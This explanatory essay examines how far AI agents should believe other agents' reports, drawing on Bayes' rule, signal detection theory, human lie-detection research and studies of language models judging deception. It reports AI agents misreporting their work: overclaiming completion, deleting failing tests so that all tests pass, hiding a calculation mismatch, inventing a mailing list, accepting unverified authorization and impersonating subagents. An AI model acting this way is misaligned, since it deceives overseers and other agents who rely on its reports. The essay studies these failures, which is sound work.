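# How Much One AI Agent Should Believe Another's Reports

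## What a report is and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions towards a goal, using tools such as a command line or a web browser and some memory of earlier work. Agents now often work in groups, where much of what one agent acts on comes only from other agents' messages. For example, one agent may tell another that the tests pass, that a source contains a certain figure, or that the user gave permission. A report is a statement like these, made by one agent (the reporter), that another (the recipient) may act on without having seen the facts itself. The recipient must decide how much to believe it. People face the same question with witnesses and colleagues, and psychologists call the ability to weigh what others say by its content and source epistemic vigilance.

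Suppose a company is moving its customer records from an old database to a new one, a process called a migration. A coordinating agent assigns the migration to a coding agent, which later reports that the migration is finished and all tests pass. (Tests are small programs that check whether software behaves as it should.) The coordinating agent hasn't seen the code or the test run. Its next steps are to connect the company's website to the new database and then delete the old one.

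An agent's report can be right that the tests passed and wrong that the job is complete. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports that coding agents gave to developers in real sessions. In one case, a database migration, new, rebuilt and recovered tables all needed the same indexes, the lookup structures that keep a database fast. Two tests of the indexes did pass, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But for tables with one type of key, the code exited before restoring the indexes, so the job was incomplete.

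Agents come to depend on reports when work is delegated. A coding agent may work for hours across many files, and Yang and colleagues point out that its report often becomes the main account of what changed, both for the developer and for any later agent that resumes the job without the earlier context. Agents also depend on reports when they share a message board. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched for software vulnerabilities, shared a forum and were told to review one another's findings. Agents also receive advice from outside. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts and access to chat servers, where they dealt with their owners, strangers and other agents. Several of these agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not.

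Training may make agents more likely to accept what other agents tell them. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) relays OpenAI's view that training models to work as subagents, under another agent's direction, played an important part in making them defer to other agents. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's behaviour and risks, mentions preliminary measurements suggesting that the model can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Making true reports and judging other agents' reports are separate skills. According to Anthropic, the later Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task, but somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it cannot verify.

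### Kinds of false report

The same false or misleading message can have several histories, and a check that exposes one of them may miss the next.

| Kind | What happened in the running example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error or confabulation | The coding agent misread the test output, or produced a result for a run that never took place | The raw output, or a fresh run |
| Overclaiming | It migrated nine tables out of twelve and reported the whole job as done | A comparison of the claim with the log of its actions |
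| Lie | It registered the failures and reported a pass to get the task accepted | Evidence outside its control |
| True statement chosen to mislead | All tests do pass, because it deleted the three that failed | Questions about what the report leaves out |
| Falsehood passed on in good faith | A testing subagent reported a pass, and the coding agent repeated it | A return to the first source |
| Impersonation | Some other program sent the message under the coding agent's name | Proof of the sender's identity |

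Honest errors can be small. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to its summary line, which gave the number of files checked, and reported "All clean." The checker prints the summary line even when it has found faults, so anyone who read the full output could have caught the mistake. When an agent confabulates, it produces plausible details that have no basis, so the recipient has no output to check them against.

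*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as a final response that asserts an action or a level of completion contradicted by evidence in the agent's own context. An agent can therefore overclaim without intending to, and even when its work turns out well. The researchers ran twelve models on five tasks that each required reading a whole set of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of full coverage, 27.5% with no mention of the gap and 19.6% with an admission of it. Telling agents to share the reading among subagents raised coverage, but 83% to 100% of incomplete reviews, depending on the model, still did not disclose that they were incomplete.

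Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the agents' jobs demanding, so these rates should not carry over to agent work in general. Yang and colleagues drew a more ordinary sample of 435 work reports, and 37.24% of them still contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Rerunning the tests would do little to expose many of these claims, because the tests often did pass. The recipient has to check whether the evidence covers everything the report claims.

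An agent lies only if what it states differs from what its own workings support, and recipients rarely see those workings. The Opus 5 system card describes an unusually clear case. The model calculated an accounting figure of 3,300, found that no multiple-choice option matched, picked the option of about 3,600, and left a subtotal out of its answer because it would have exposed the mismatch. The evidence is usually weaker. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* covers a batch of emails in which agents made false statements to charities and journalists, but does not call these lies because nobody knows the intent. Whether a false report is a lie or an honest mistake matters to the recipient mainly in choosing a remedy. A lying agent can lie again when challenged, while one that made an honest mistake may correct it. Agents corrected themselves when challenged in all the cases from which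 Yang and colleagues built their classification, but the cases were selected for that feature, so they cannot show how often a challenge works.

A recipient that only looks for false sentences will miss misleading omissions. Among Grok-4.6's 82 incomplete runs in the file-reading study, 8 contained an explicit false claim of full coverage and 54 did not mention the gap. Whether the model in any sense chose to omit it is unknown, but the effect on a reader is the same. A form with compulsory fields helps. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026) gives the example of a travel-booking agent that receives a form with the departure airport left empty, so it stops and asks instead of assuming. For the migration, the fields might be the number of tests run, the number skipped or deleted, and the version of the code tested.

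An agent can pass on a falsehood in good faith, so its sincerity doesn't show that its report is true. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how the model o3, while organising an event with three other agents in 2025, invented a mailing list of 93 people. When asked to look up the list, another agent created an empty file with a suitable name. All four then spent four days trying to recover the list, while people repeatedly told them that it had never existed. Questioning the other three about their honesty would not have exposed the error.

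An agent's good reputation is no reason to believe a report if another agent is impersonating it. In one run in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), the experimenters swapped the labels on two subagents, so that an outside model appeared to belong to the coordinating agent's own model family. The coordinating agent had the mislabelled subagent install a software package, received a report of success, and called no independent verifier before or after. A single run cannot show that the label caused the trust, but it does show that a mislabelled agent can make a permanent change to a system without an independent check.

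### How far one report should move belief

Belief here means the probability that the recipient assigns to a claim, whatever one thinks about whether language models have beliefs in the human sense. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a report should change it. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

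The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the coordinating agent gives a 70% chance that the tests pass before any message arrives, and the coding agent reports "pass" 98% of the time when the tests pass and 20% of the time when they don't. The initial odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.20 = 4.9. A "pass" report therefore raises the odds to 2.33 × 4.9 = 11.4 and the probability to 11.4 / 12.4, about 92%.

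Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 such jobs, the tests pass in 700, and 686 of those produce a "pass" report. The tests do not pass in the other 300, but 60 of those also produce a "pass" report. So 686 of the 746 "pass" reports are true.

The 20% rate of false passes is the main limit on how much the report can raise belief. If the coding agent reported every real pass, raising 98% to 100%, belief would still end at about 92%. If it instead cut its false passes from 20% to 5%, belief would reach 98%. An agent that always reports "pass" has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its report leaves belief at 70%, however confident the wording.

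A "fail" report from the same agent carries much more weight. Its likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.80, or one fortieth, which takes belief from 70% down to between 5% and 6%. Real agents' admissions of failure also seem to be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of them claims of completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small. Even if one in ten such admissions were false, a sample of 21 would contain no false ones about a tenth of the time. But the direction is what one would expect if agents gain more from appearing to finish than from appearing to fail.

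The 92% applies only to the claim about the tests. If one in ten migrations that pass their tests is still incomplete, the probability that both halves of the message are true is 0.92 × 0.9, or about 83%.

### Discrimination and leaning

A recipient that sorts reports into true and false can be good or bad at telling them apart, and it can also lean towards belief or towards doubt. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. Treat a false report as the thing to detect. The hit rate is then the share of false reports that the judge calls false, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true reports that the judge calls false. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

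d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first quantity, d′ (read "d-prime"), measures discrimination and is zero when a judge labels the same proportion of true and false reports as false. The second, c, measures the judge's leaning. When false reports are the target, a positive c means the judge leans towards belief, and a negative c means it leans towards doubt.

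Suppose a judge reads 100 false reports and 100 true ones, then receives a stern warning about dishonest agents and reads another 100 of each.

| | False reports called false | True reports called false | Correct, of 200 | Share judged true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 50 | 16 | 134 | 67% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| After the warning | 84 | 50 | 134 | 33% | 0.99 | −0.50 |

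After the warning, the judge catches 34 more false reports but wrongly doubts 34 more true ones, so its overall accuracy is unchanged. Before the warning it showed a truth bias, the tendency to judge messages true more often than false regardless of whether they are true. The warning reversed that bias without changing how well the judge tells true reports from false ones. Accuracy is unchanged only because half the reports are false. If only one in ten were false, the same rates would make the judge right 81% of the time before the warning and 53% after.

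*Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) explains a long-standing finding in perception research that a stricter standard for reporting a faint stimulus lowers both false alarms and hits. Something similar may happen when models oversee other models. One hypothesis in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is that a longer account of the steps behind a piece of work makes an overseeing model reject more correct work, without necessarily changing its ability to tell good from bad. Telling an agent to "be more sceptical" may likewise make it reject more reports without making it better at telling true ones from false ones. Anthropic found that some agents relied on a source that was lying to them, and that some groups overlooked the one member who held the decisive fact. A general increase in suspicion would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

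### Believing a report and relying on it

Belief is a probability, while reliance is acting as though the report were true. How much an agent should rely on a report depends on the stakes as well as on its belief. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes how, in signal detection theory, the best threshold for a decision depends on the payoffs. This threshold is separate from how well the judge distinguishes signal from noise.

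The coordinating agent is 92% confident that the tests pass. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose nothing else matters and acting at once saves an hour if the report is true. If the next step is to draft the user guide, a false report wastes two hours, so the expected gain from going ahead is 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 2, or about three quarters of an hour. If the next step is to delete the old database, a false report might lead to a hundred hours of recovery work, so going ahead loses about seven hours on average. The agent's confidence is the same in both cases, but the break-even point, which is the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, is 67% for the guide and 99% for the deletion. The agent should write the guide and hold off on the deletion, at least until it has considered how long a check would take.

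Trust is calibrated when belief and reliance match how often the reporter is right and how much harm an error would do. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026), which is about people using AI, argues for judging calibration against the evidence a person holds, so someone who accepts a claim they had no reason to doubt is calibrated even if it proves false. By that standard, a coordinating agent that is 92% confident in the reports it accepts will be wrong about one time in twelve without any fault in its reasoning.

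Kubsch also distinguishes relying on a claim in a single decision from adding it to what one knows. Agents with memory face both choices. In the mailing list incident, AI Digest observed that the other agents tended to believe o3's inventions and write them into their own memories as facts. An agent that stores "tests pass" instead of "the coding agent reported that tests pass, 92%" has turned a belief into a certainty, and it will rely on that certainty in every later decision that uses the entry.

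## How well people detect lies

The coordinating agent reached 92% because it knew how often the coding agent reports a pass when the tests have failed. A recipient without such a record has only the message to judge by. Psychologists have tested people in that position for decades and found that they do only slightly better than a coin toss at distinguishing lies from true statements. Nearly all of this research is about deliberate lies. Honest mistakes are probably even harder to detect from a speaker's manner, because the speaker believes them.

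### The basic result

The standard figures come from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It covers 206 documents, 73 unpublished, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 16 speakers each made one statement of just under a minute, and about 40 judges, usually students, watched the recordings and called each statement a lie or the truth. For 343 of the 384 groups of judges, half the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges had training, used a device such as a polygraph, or already knew the speaker.

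On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Results varied little from study to study. Fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%, and the best scored 73%.

In signal detection terms, with lies as the target, the hit rate is 0.47 and the false-alarm rate is 0.39 (1 − 0.61):

d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.08 + 0.28 = 0.20

c = −½ × [z(0.47) + z(0.39)] = −½ × (−0.08 − 0.28) = 0.18

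The judges lean slightly towards belief and can barely tell lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for 207 groups and found a mean of 0.24. Averaging the groups' results before calculating d′ gives 0.20. A judge with a d′ of 0.20 who sees one lie and one truth side by side will pick out the lie about 56% of the time.

These rates also determine how much an impression of honesty should change a belief. People call a statement true 61% of the time when it is true and 53% of the time when it is a lie, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.15. Suppose the coordinating agent is 70% sure that the tests pass and detects lies as well as people do. If the coding agent sounds honest, the coordinating agent should raise its belief to 73%. If the coding agent sounds dishonest, it should lower its belief to 66%.

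Professional experience hardly helps people detect lies. In 19 studies, police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and other presumed experts judged the same statements as people without their experience did. The experts scored a fortieth of a standard deviation lower, a difference well within chance. Across the wider literature, experts were somewhat more inclined to suspect a lie.

Researchers disagree about whether a few people are better at detecting lies than the rest. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports findings by Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman that a minority of psychotherapists and police officers are very accurate about the kinds of lie they know from their work. Bond and DePaulo disagreed, based on estimates of how people would score on an infinitely long test. Test length matters because some people score high on short tests by luck. If 100 people guess whether each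 of 16 statements is a lie, about four of them will get at least 12 right.

Most of the variation between groups of judges comes from how suspicious they are. Groups that caught more lies also tended to recognise fewer truths, with a correlation of −0.53. The stern warning had the same effect on the judge in the earlier example.

Seeing the speaker does little to help people detect lies. Judges who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who only listened and 54% for those who watched with sound. In experiments that compared the media directly, judges who read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video and about as well as those who heard the speaker. So the lack of a face and voice doesn't explain why an agent's text message is hard to judge.

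### Why the cues don't help

Researchers have suggested that accuracy is low either because people look for the wrong signs of lying or because lying produces few signs to find.

People seem to look for the wrong signs of lying, and even the valid signs are weak. In 51 of 58 countries surveyed, people named averted eyes more often than any other sign of a lie, but averted eyes are not a valid sign. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues relate to lying. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories were less compelling, but many of the cues had little or no connection with lying. Even the amount of detail in a statement, one of the more useful cues, had a correlation of only −0.20 with lying, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one.

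Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the two explanations against each other. They used the lens model, a method from the psychologist Egon Brunswik for studying judgments that people base on imperfect cues. It splits accuracy, here the correlation between whether speakers lied and whether judges thought so, into three parts:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of the judgments × match

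0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The 0.36 measures how well a statistical combination of cues predicts who is lying, and the 0.63 measures how well such a combination predicts whom the judges will call a liar. The 0.93 is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, which means judges give the cues nearly the right relative weights. Eye contact is only weakly related to people's actual judgments (a correlation of −0.15), even though they say they look for averted eyes. They rely far more on whether the speaker seems incompetent or ambivalent.

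Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 by division because they could not measure it directly. It is approximate, since the other three figures come from different collections of studies. But they also found 25 groups of speakers for which researchers had measured both the real cues and the judges' cues. In those groups too, the cues that went with lying were mostly the ones that led judges to suspect it, with a correlation of 0.72.

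The equation also suggests that better evidence would improve accuracy more than better judges would. If judges used the existing cues perfectly, the second and third terms would both be 1, and accuracy would rise from 0.21 to 0.36. In other fields where researchers have applied the lens model, cues predict the thing being judged with an average correlation of 0.80. If lies were that predictable, the same imperfect judges would reach 0.80 × 0.63 × 0.93, or 0.47. Hartwig and Bond likewise favor making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently over teaching people which cues to watch.

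Matsumoto and Hwang (2020) argue that this is too pessimistic because combinations of behaviours can be informative even where single ones are not. They cite a later meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond in which combined cues separated lies from truths with nearly 68% accuracy. This is a real improvement, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.9, but it comes from statistical analysis of behaviour that researchers had coded, and people judging in real time do much worse. An accuracy of 68% would also produce many false accusations where lies are rare. Among 1,000 statements of which 100 are lies, a method that is right 68% of the time about both lies and truths would flag 68 lies and 288 truths.

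### How accuracy depends on the share of lies

Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine put the effect of the mix of lies and truths into a formula in 2001:

accuracy = share of truths × truth accuracy + share of lies × lie accuracy

In the meta-analysis, people correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies. At those rates, if 90% of statements are true, a judge would be right about 60% of the time (0.9 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 0.47). The table also covers two other mixes of truths and lies, and compares the judge with someone who believes everything.

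| Share of statements that are true | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of believing everything | Share of "lie" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 12% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 48% | 10% | 92% |

The judge is equally good at telling lies from truths in every row. When 90% of statements are true, trying to spot the lies is much less accurate than believing everything, and seven out of eight accusations are wrong. When only 10% are true, nearly all the accusations are right, but the judge's accuracy is 48%, compared with 90% for disbelieving everything.

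On these figures, a person's judgment is more accurate than believing every statement or disbelieving every statement only when between about 46% and 55% of statements are true. Experimenters nearly always make 50% of the statements true, which is within that range, but the share in everyday conversation is probably far outside it. This comparison treats a missed lie and a false accusation as equally bad, which they often are not.

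The formula assumes that accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies stay the same when the share of lies changes. This seems to hold fairly well in experiments. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues) reports three experiments, with 568 participants in all, that varied the share of lies. Overall accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of truths, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched, and whether or not they already knew the speaker.

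Judee Burgoon, who developed interpersonal deception theory with David Buller, disputes the idea behind the formula. According to their theory, people in conversation are sensitive to whether the other person is being truthful. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to Burgoon, defends the view that truth bias makes people insensitive to lies, and that the share of lies therefore affects accuracy in conversation too.

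Outside the laboratory, the mix of truths and lies may not stay fixed for long. Bond and DePaulo point out that both listeners and liars have some idea of how common lying is in a given setting. Liars who can choose where to lie will probably choose the settings where people are most trusting.

### Truth-default theory

If people are poor at spotting lies and most statements are true, believing others by default is sensible. Levine developed this idea into truth-default theory, which describes when people believe others, when they become suspicious and when they conclude that someone has lied.

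Levine's theory, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, starts from the premise that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be. *The truth comes naturally! Does it?* (2014) finds support for this in cognitive psychology, but also describes a competing theory in which lying may come just as naturally.

Listeners normally believe what they hear without considering that it might be a lie. This truth-default goes further than truth bias, which people can show even after thinking carefully about whether each statement is a lie. Experiments remove the default by asking people to look for lies. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that without this prompting, people often don't think of deception, and their accuracy at detecting lies as they hear them approaches zero. If he is right, the 47% accuracy found in the laboratory is much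 too high for ordinary life.

Something has to trigger suspicion. Levine's 2014 article on the theory lists an apparent motive to lie, a dishonest manner, a message that contradicts itself, a conflict with known facts, and a warning from a third party. In the migration example, a log showing that the test run took two seconds would conflict with what the coordinating agent knows about the tests. If another agent reported that the test system was broken, that would be a third-party warning.

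A trigger makes the listener suspicious only if it is strong enough to cross a threshold. The suspicious listener then searches memory or looks for new evidence. If that evidence crosses a second threshold, the listener concludes that the statement is a lie. Otherwise, the listener may stay suspicious or go back to believing.

Levine also proposed in 2010 that accuracy in experiments is slightly above 50% because a few liars are transparent, while the rest look no different from honest people. If judges catch every transparent liar and suspect the others 39% of the time, as they do truth-tellers, only about one liar in eight needs to be transparent for judges to catch 47% of lies.

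Whether the default serves people well depends on how common lies are. Serota, Levine and Boster asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the previous 24 hours (*The Prevalence of Lying in America*, 2010). The average was 1.65, but 60% reported none, and about 5% of respondents had told nearly half of all the lies. Most people were therefore far more honest that day than the average suggests. The researchers found the same pattern in a sample of students and in data from earlier research.

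People may lie in a survey about how much they lie. Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere partly answered this objection in 2014 by finding that people who reported more lies also cheated more for money in a dice task. But neither method measures how common lying is in a particular workplace or market, and a default level of trust that suits conversations among friends may work poorly with strangers who want money.

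In Levine's first experiment, published in 1990, participants tended to believe what they were told even when the experimenters had made them highly suspicious. He put this down to lazy or faulty thinking, but he now regards the default as useful. People need to take most statements at face value to communicate at all, and where most statements are true, this usually leads them to the right conclusion. He adds the condition that being fooled must do little harm. Where deception is common or does serious harm, he thinks suspicion is useful, provided people direct it at the right situations.

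Chris Street, the theory's most prominent critic, objects that it is hard to test. In *ALIED* (Street, 2015), he notes that the list of triggers is open-ended, so supporters can explain any judgment that someone is lying by saying something must have triggered it. He credits the theory with bringing together decades of findings but thinks it describes them better than it predicts new ones.

### Other accounts of why people believe

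Levine drew on an older and stronger claim by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that understanding a statement begins with believing it. In his view, a person can reject the statement only in a second step, which takes effort and can be prevented by a distraction. Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested this in 1990 with invented facts about a foreign language, such as "a monishna is a star". After each statement, participants saw whether it was true or false, and on some trials a tone interrupted them as they took this in. The interruption made them more likely to remember false statements as true, but no more likely to remember true statements as false.

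The asymmetry fits Gilbert's account, but there is another explanation. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, suggest that distracted people remain undecided, and that when an experimenter forces them to choose, they guess "true" because most statements are true. If so, the bias should disappear when people can say they are unsure, and Street and Kingstone found that it did. Street also cites experiments in which people disbelieved as quickly and easily as they believed, which should not happen if disbelief always takes an extra step.

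Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues disagree with Gilbert for a different reason. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), they argue that communication could not have survived in human evolution if it had regularly left listeners worse off, so people must have ways of filtering what others tell them. Listeners check whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits what they already believe. Sperber and colleagues compare trust to walking along a crowded street, where people don't worry about collisions but keep a rough watch on where everyone is going and pay closer attention when somebody moves strangely.

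Sperber and Mercier also object that Gilbert's participants had no reason to care whether a monishna is a star and knew nothing that could count against it, so they had no basis for vigilance. Their account is harder to distinguish from Levine's. He holds that people don't consider deception until something prompts them, while Sperber and Mercier hold that people monitor for it all the time at a low level. Constant monitoring that seldom raises suspicion would produce much the same behaviour as a default of trust that is occasionally interrupted.

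The low scores in lie-detection experiments do not refute epistemic vigilance. The experimenters hide the speaker's past record and incentives and usually choose topics the judge knows nothing about, so a vigilant listener has little to use except the speaker's manner. The results are a bigger problem for philosophers who think listeners can monitor sincerity directly. *Deception detection research* criticises Elizabeth Fricker's theory of testimony on these grounds, arguing that it builds on a folk theory of how liars behave and how people catch them.

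In Street's own account, the adaptive lie detector, truth bias is an informed guess. People use information about the particular statement, such as a confession or the amount of detail, when it is informative. When it is not, they rely on information about statements in general, such as how often salespeople lie. Since cues to lying are usually weak and most people usually tell the truth, this produces a truth bias in most settings. Where people expect lies, it should produce a bias towards disbelief.

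This is close to Bayes' rule, where the context gives the odds before the message arrives and the cues give the likelihood ratio. When 90% of speakers are honest, the odds of honesty are 9 to 1. A cue that is 1.2 times as common in lies as in truths lowers them only to 7.5 to 1, so honesty is still the better guess. A confession of lying would have a likelihood ratio in the hundreds or thousands, enough to outweigh the context. Street adds that a sensible judgment of this kind can still be wrong, because the listener may misjudge how often people lie in that context.

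Levine and Street later compared their theories in *Lie–truth judgments* (2024), where they locate the difference in how people reach a judgment. In Street's account, people decide whether someone is lying or honest by the same process, weighing information according to how diagnostic they think it is. Levine's account holds that people believe passively and need a trigger only to judge that someone is lying. Biases towards disbelief exist, which is some evidence for Street's account. However, Levine has never seen one in his own data, and his theory does allow people to weigh evidence once they are suspicious. Both accounts predict that people will mostly believe a message when lies are rare and the message offers few clues.

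### How far laboratory lies resemble real ones

Critics have long complained that the lies in this research are trivial. A student who lies about an opinion on camera has little to lose, while a suspect or a fraudster may have a great deal to lose and may give more away. Some evidence supports this. DePaulo and colleagues found that cues to lying were stronger when speakers were motivated to succeed, especially when their self-image was at stake. In experiments that varied motivation directly, Bond and DePaulo found that judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when speakers were motivated.

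The improvement is small, though, and it disappears in comparisons between studies, where judges scored 53% with unmotivated speakers and 54% with motivated ones. Judges also believed motivated speakers less often, whether or not they were lying, perhaps because people who are afraid of not being believed look nervous. Researchers have since studied murderers' lies, criminal interrogations and lies between lovers. Bond and DePaulo report accuracy within a few points of 50% for high-stakes lies too.

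Paying people to do well doesn't seem to change much either. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, students recorded 200 videos about news events, half of them lies, and earned more if viewers believed them. The viewers earned more for judging correctly, but they were still not much better than chance. The students had expected viewers to believe their true videos 67% of the time and their false ones 51%, so they overestimated how much their lying would show.

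A more serious complaint, which Bond and DePaulo accept, is that the experiments remove the information people normally use to detect lies. The judges had to decide immediately, could not look anything up and did not know what the speaker stood to gain. The experimenters also made everyone lie, including people who hardly ever do, so the judges could not benefit from knowing who lies often.

People detect lies much more accurately when they have the right information. Street describes a 2013 experiment by Bond, Howard and colleagues in which judges who knew the motive behind each statement were almost perfectly accurate. In that experiment the motive revealed whether a statement was a lie, which it seldom does in real life, so the result doesn't show how often people have such decisive evidence. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* notes in its review of earlier research that familiarity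 with the situation and information about the context also raise accuracy.

Outside the laboratory, people seldom discover a lie by watching the liar. Bond and DePaulo cite a 2002 study by Park, Levine and colleagues in which people described how they had found out about a lie. It had often taken days, weeks or months, and they had usually learned the truth from physical evidence or from other people. The study covers only lies that people eventually discovered, so it cannot show how many they missed. The coordinating agent can check a report right away by opening the test log and the new database before it deletes anything.

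## How well language models detect falsehoods by reading a message

The coordinating agent is a language model, so the results for people may not apply to it. Before it opens any log, it has only the coding agent's message. To test what a model can learn from a message alone, researchers have mostly used statements that psychologists collected to test people, which makes it easy to compare models with people.

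### Early models and the wording of the request

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) gathered nearly 1,000 judgments from people and from language models such as GPT-4. People were right 50% to 53% of the time and judged 59% to 64% of the messages true, while the models judged 67% to 99% true. GPT-4 did not suspect deception unless asked to assess honesty, which is how truth-default theory describes people.

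Much of the spread from 67% to 99% came from the wording of the request. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) lists the earlier results by prompt. When the request only asked whether the writer was lying, the models recognised nearly every true message but only 1% of the lies. When the request said that half the messages were lies, they recognised 78% of the true messages and 45% of the lies.

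When the request gave the share of lies, the models' accuracy rose from 51% to 61%, mostly because they became less inclined to call messages true. With lies as the target, their bias toward answering "true" (c) fell from 2.6 with the neutral request to 0.5, while their ability to tell lies from truths (d′) was similar, at about 0.5 and 0.6. If half the messages are lies, a judge that calls nearly everything true will score about 50% even if it has some ability to tell them apart. The neutral d′ is only a rough estimate because it depends on the few messages the models called false.

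### Newer models

Barkett and colleagues then ran a larger test on eight newer models. Each model judged 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, under three prompts, for 4,800 judgments in all. Six of the models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same company. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models judged 59% of the reviews true on average, and the ordinary ones 71%.

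Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have less truth bias than other models but still more than people. Their figures only weakly support both claims. The reasoning models' average of 59% is at the bottom of the human range of 59% to 64%. The averages leave out the two unpaired models, a reasoning model that judged 88.5% of the reviews true and an ordinary one that judged 42% true. With all eight models, the averages are 67% for reasoning models and 64% for the rest.

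The table compares the neutral prompt with one that warned the text might be deceptive. The d′ and c values are calculated from the published accuracy rates.

| Model | Prompt | Truths recognised | Lies recognised | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Neutral | 75% | 59% | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| o3 | Warning | 74% | 75% | 1.32 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Neutral | 86% | 53% | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Warning | 39% | 80% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
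| DeepSeek R1 | Neutral | 95% | 10% | 0.36 | 1.46 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Warning | 80% | 42% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | Neutral | 99% | 10% | 1.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | Warning | 98% | 12% | 0.88 | 1.61 |

The warning made seven of the eight models judge fewer reviews true, but d′ rose in three models and fell in five. With 100 true and 100 fake reviews, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2 or more, so many of the changes in d′ could be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from judging two thirds of the reviews true to fewer than a third, and probably became worse at telling true reviews from fake ones.

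Accuracy alone can understate how well a model tells fake reviews from real ones. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 was right only 54.5% of the time, compared with 67% for o3, but its d′, which measures how well it separates the two kinds of review, was about as high. It called only eleven reviews false, and ten of those were fake. A designer who looked only at accuracy might reject a model that rarely calls a review false but is nearly always right when it does.

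Barkett and colleagues attribute high accuracy on truths and low accuracy on lies to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. But the prompts gave no hint of what the user thought about the reviews, and a general tendency to believe would produce the same figures.

### Judging recordings of people

Models do not always lean towards belief. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 experiments in which Google's gemini-1.5-flash judged audio and video recordings of people. The more than 19,000 AI participants were all this one model in different roles, so their number doesn't make the results more likely to hold for other models.

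The model was most accurate (57.7%) on recordings of people talking about their friends, and it judged 71.7% of those statements true. When shown people denying that they had cheated, it judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one study the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. Those rates give a d′ of 0.21, almost the same as the 0.20 for people, and show a strong bias towards disbelief (c = −0.97).

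A leaning toward judging statements to be lies causes many errors where most people are honest. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, people judge the interviews with over 70% accuracy, but the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the mix of truths and lies was realistic.

### Giving models a theory of lying

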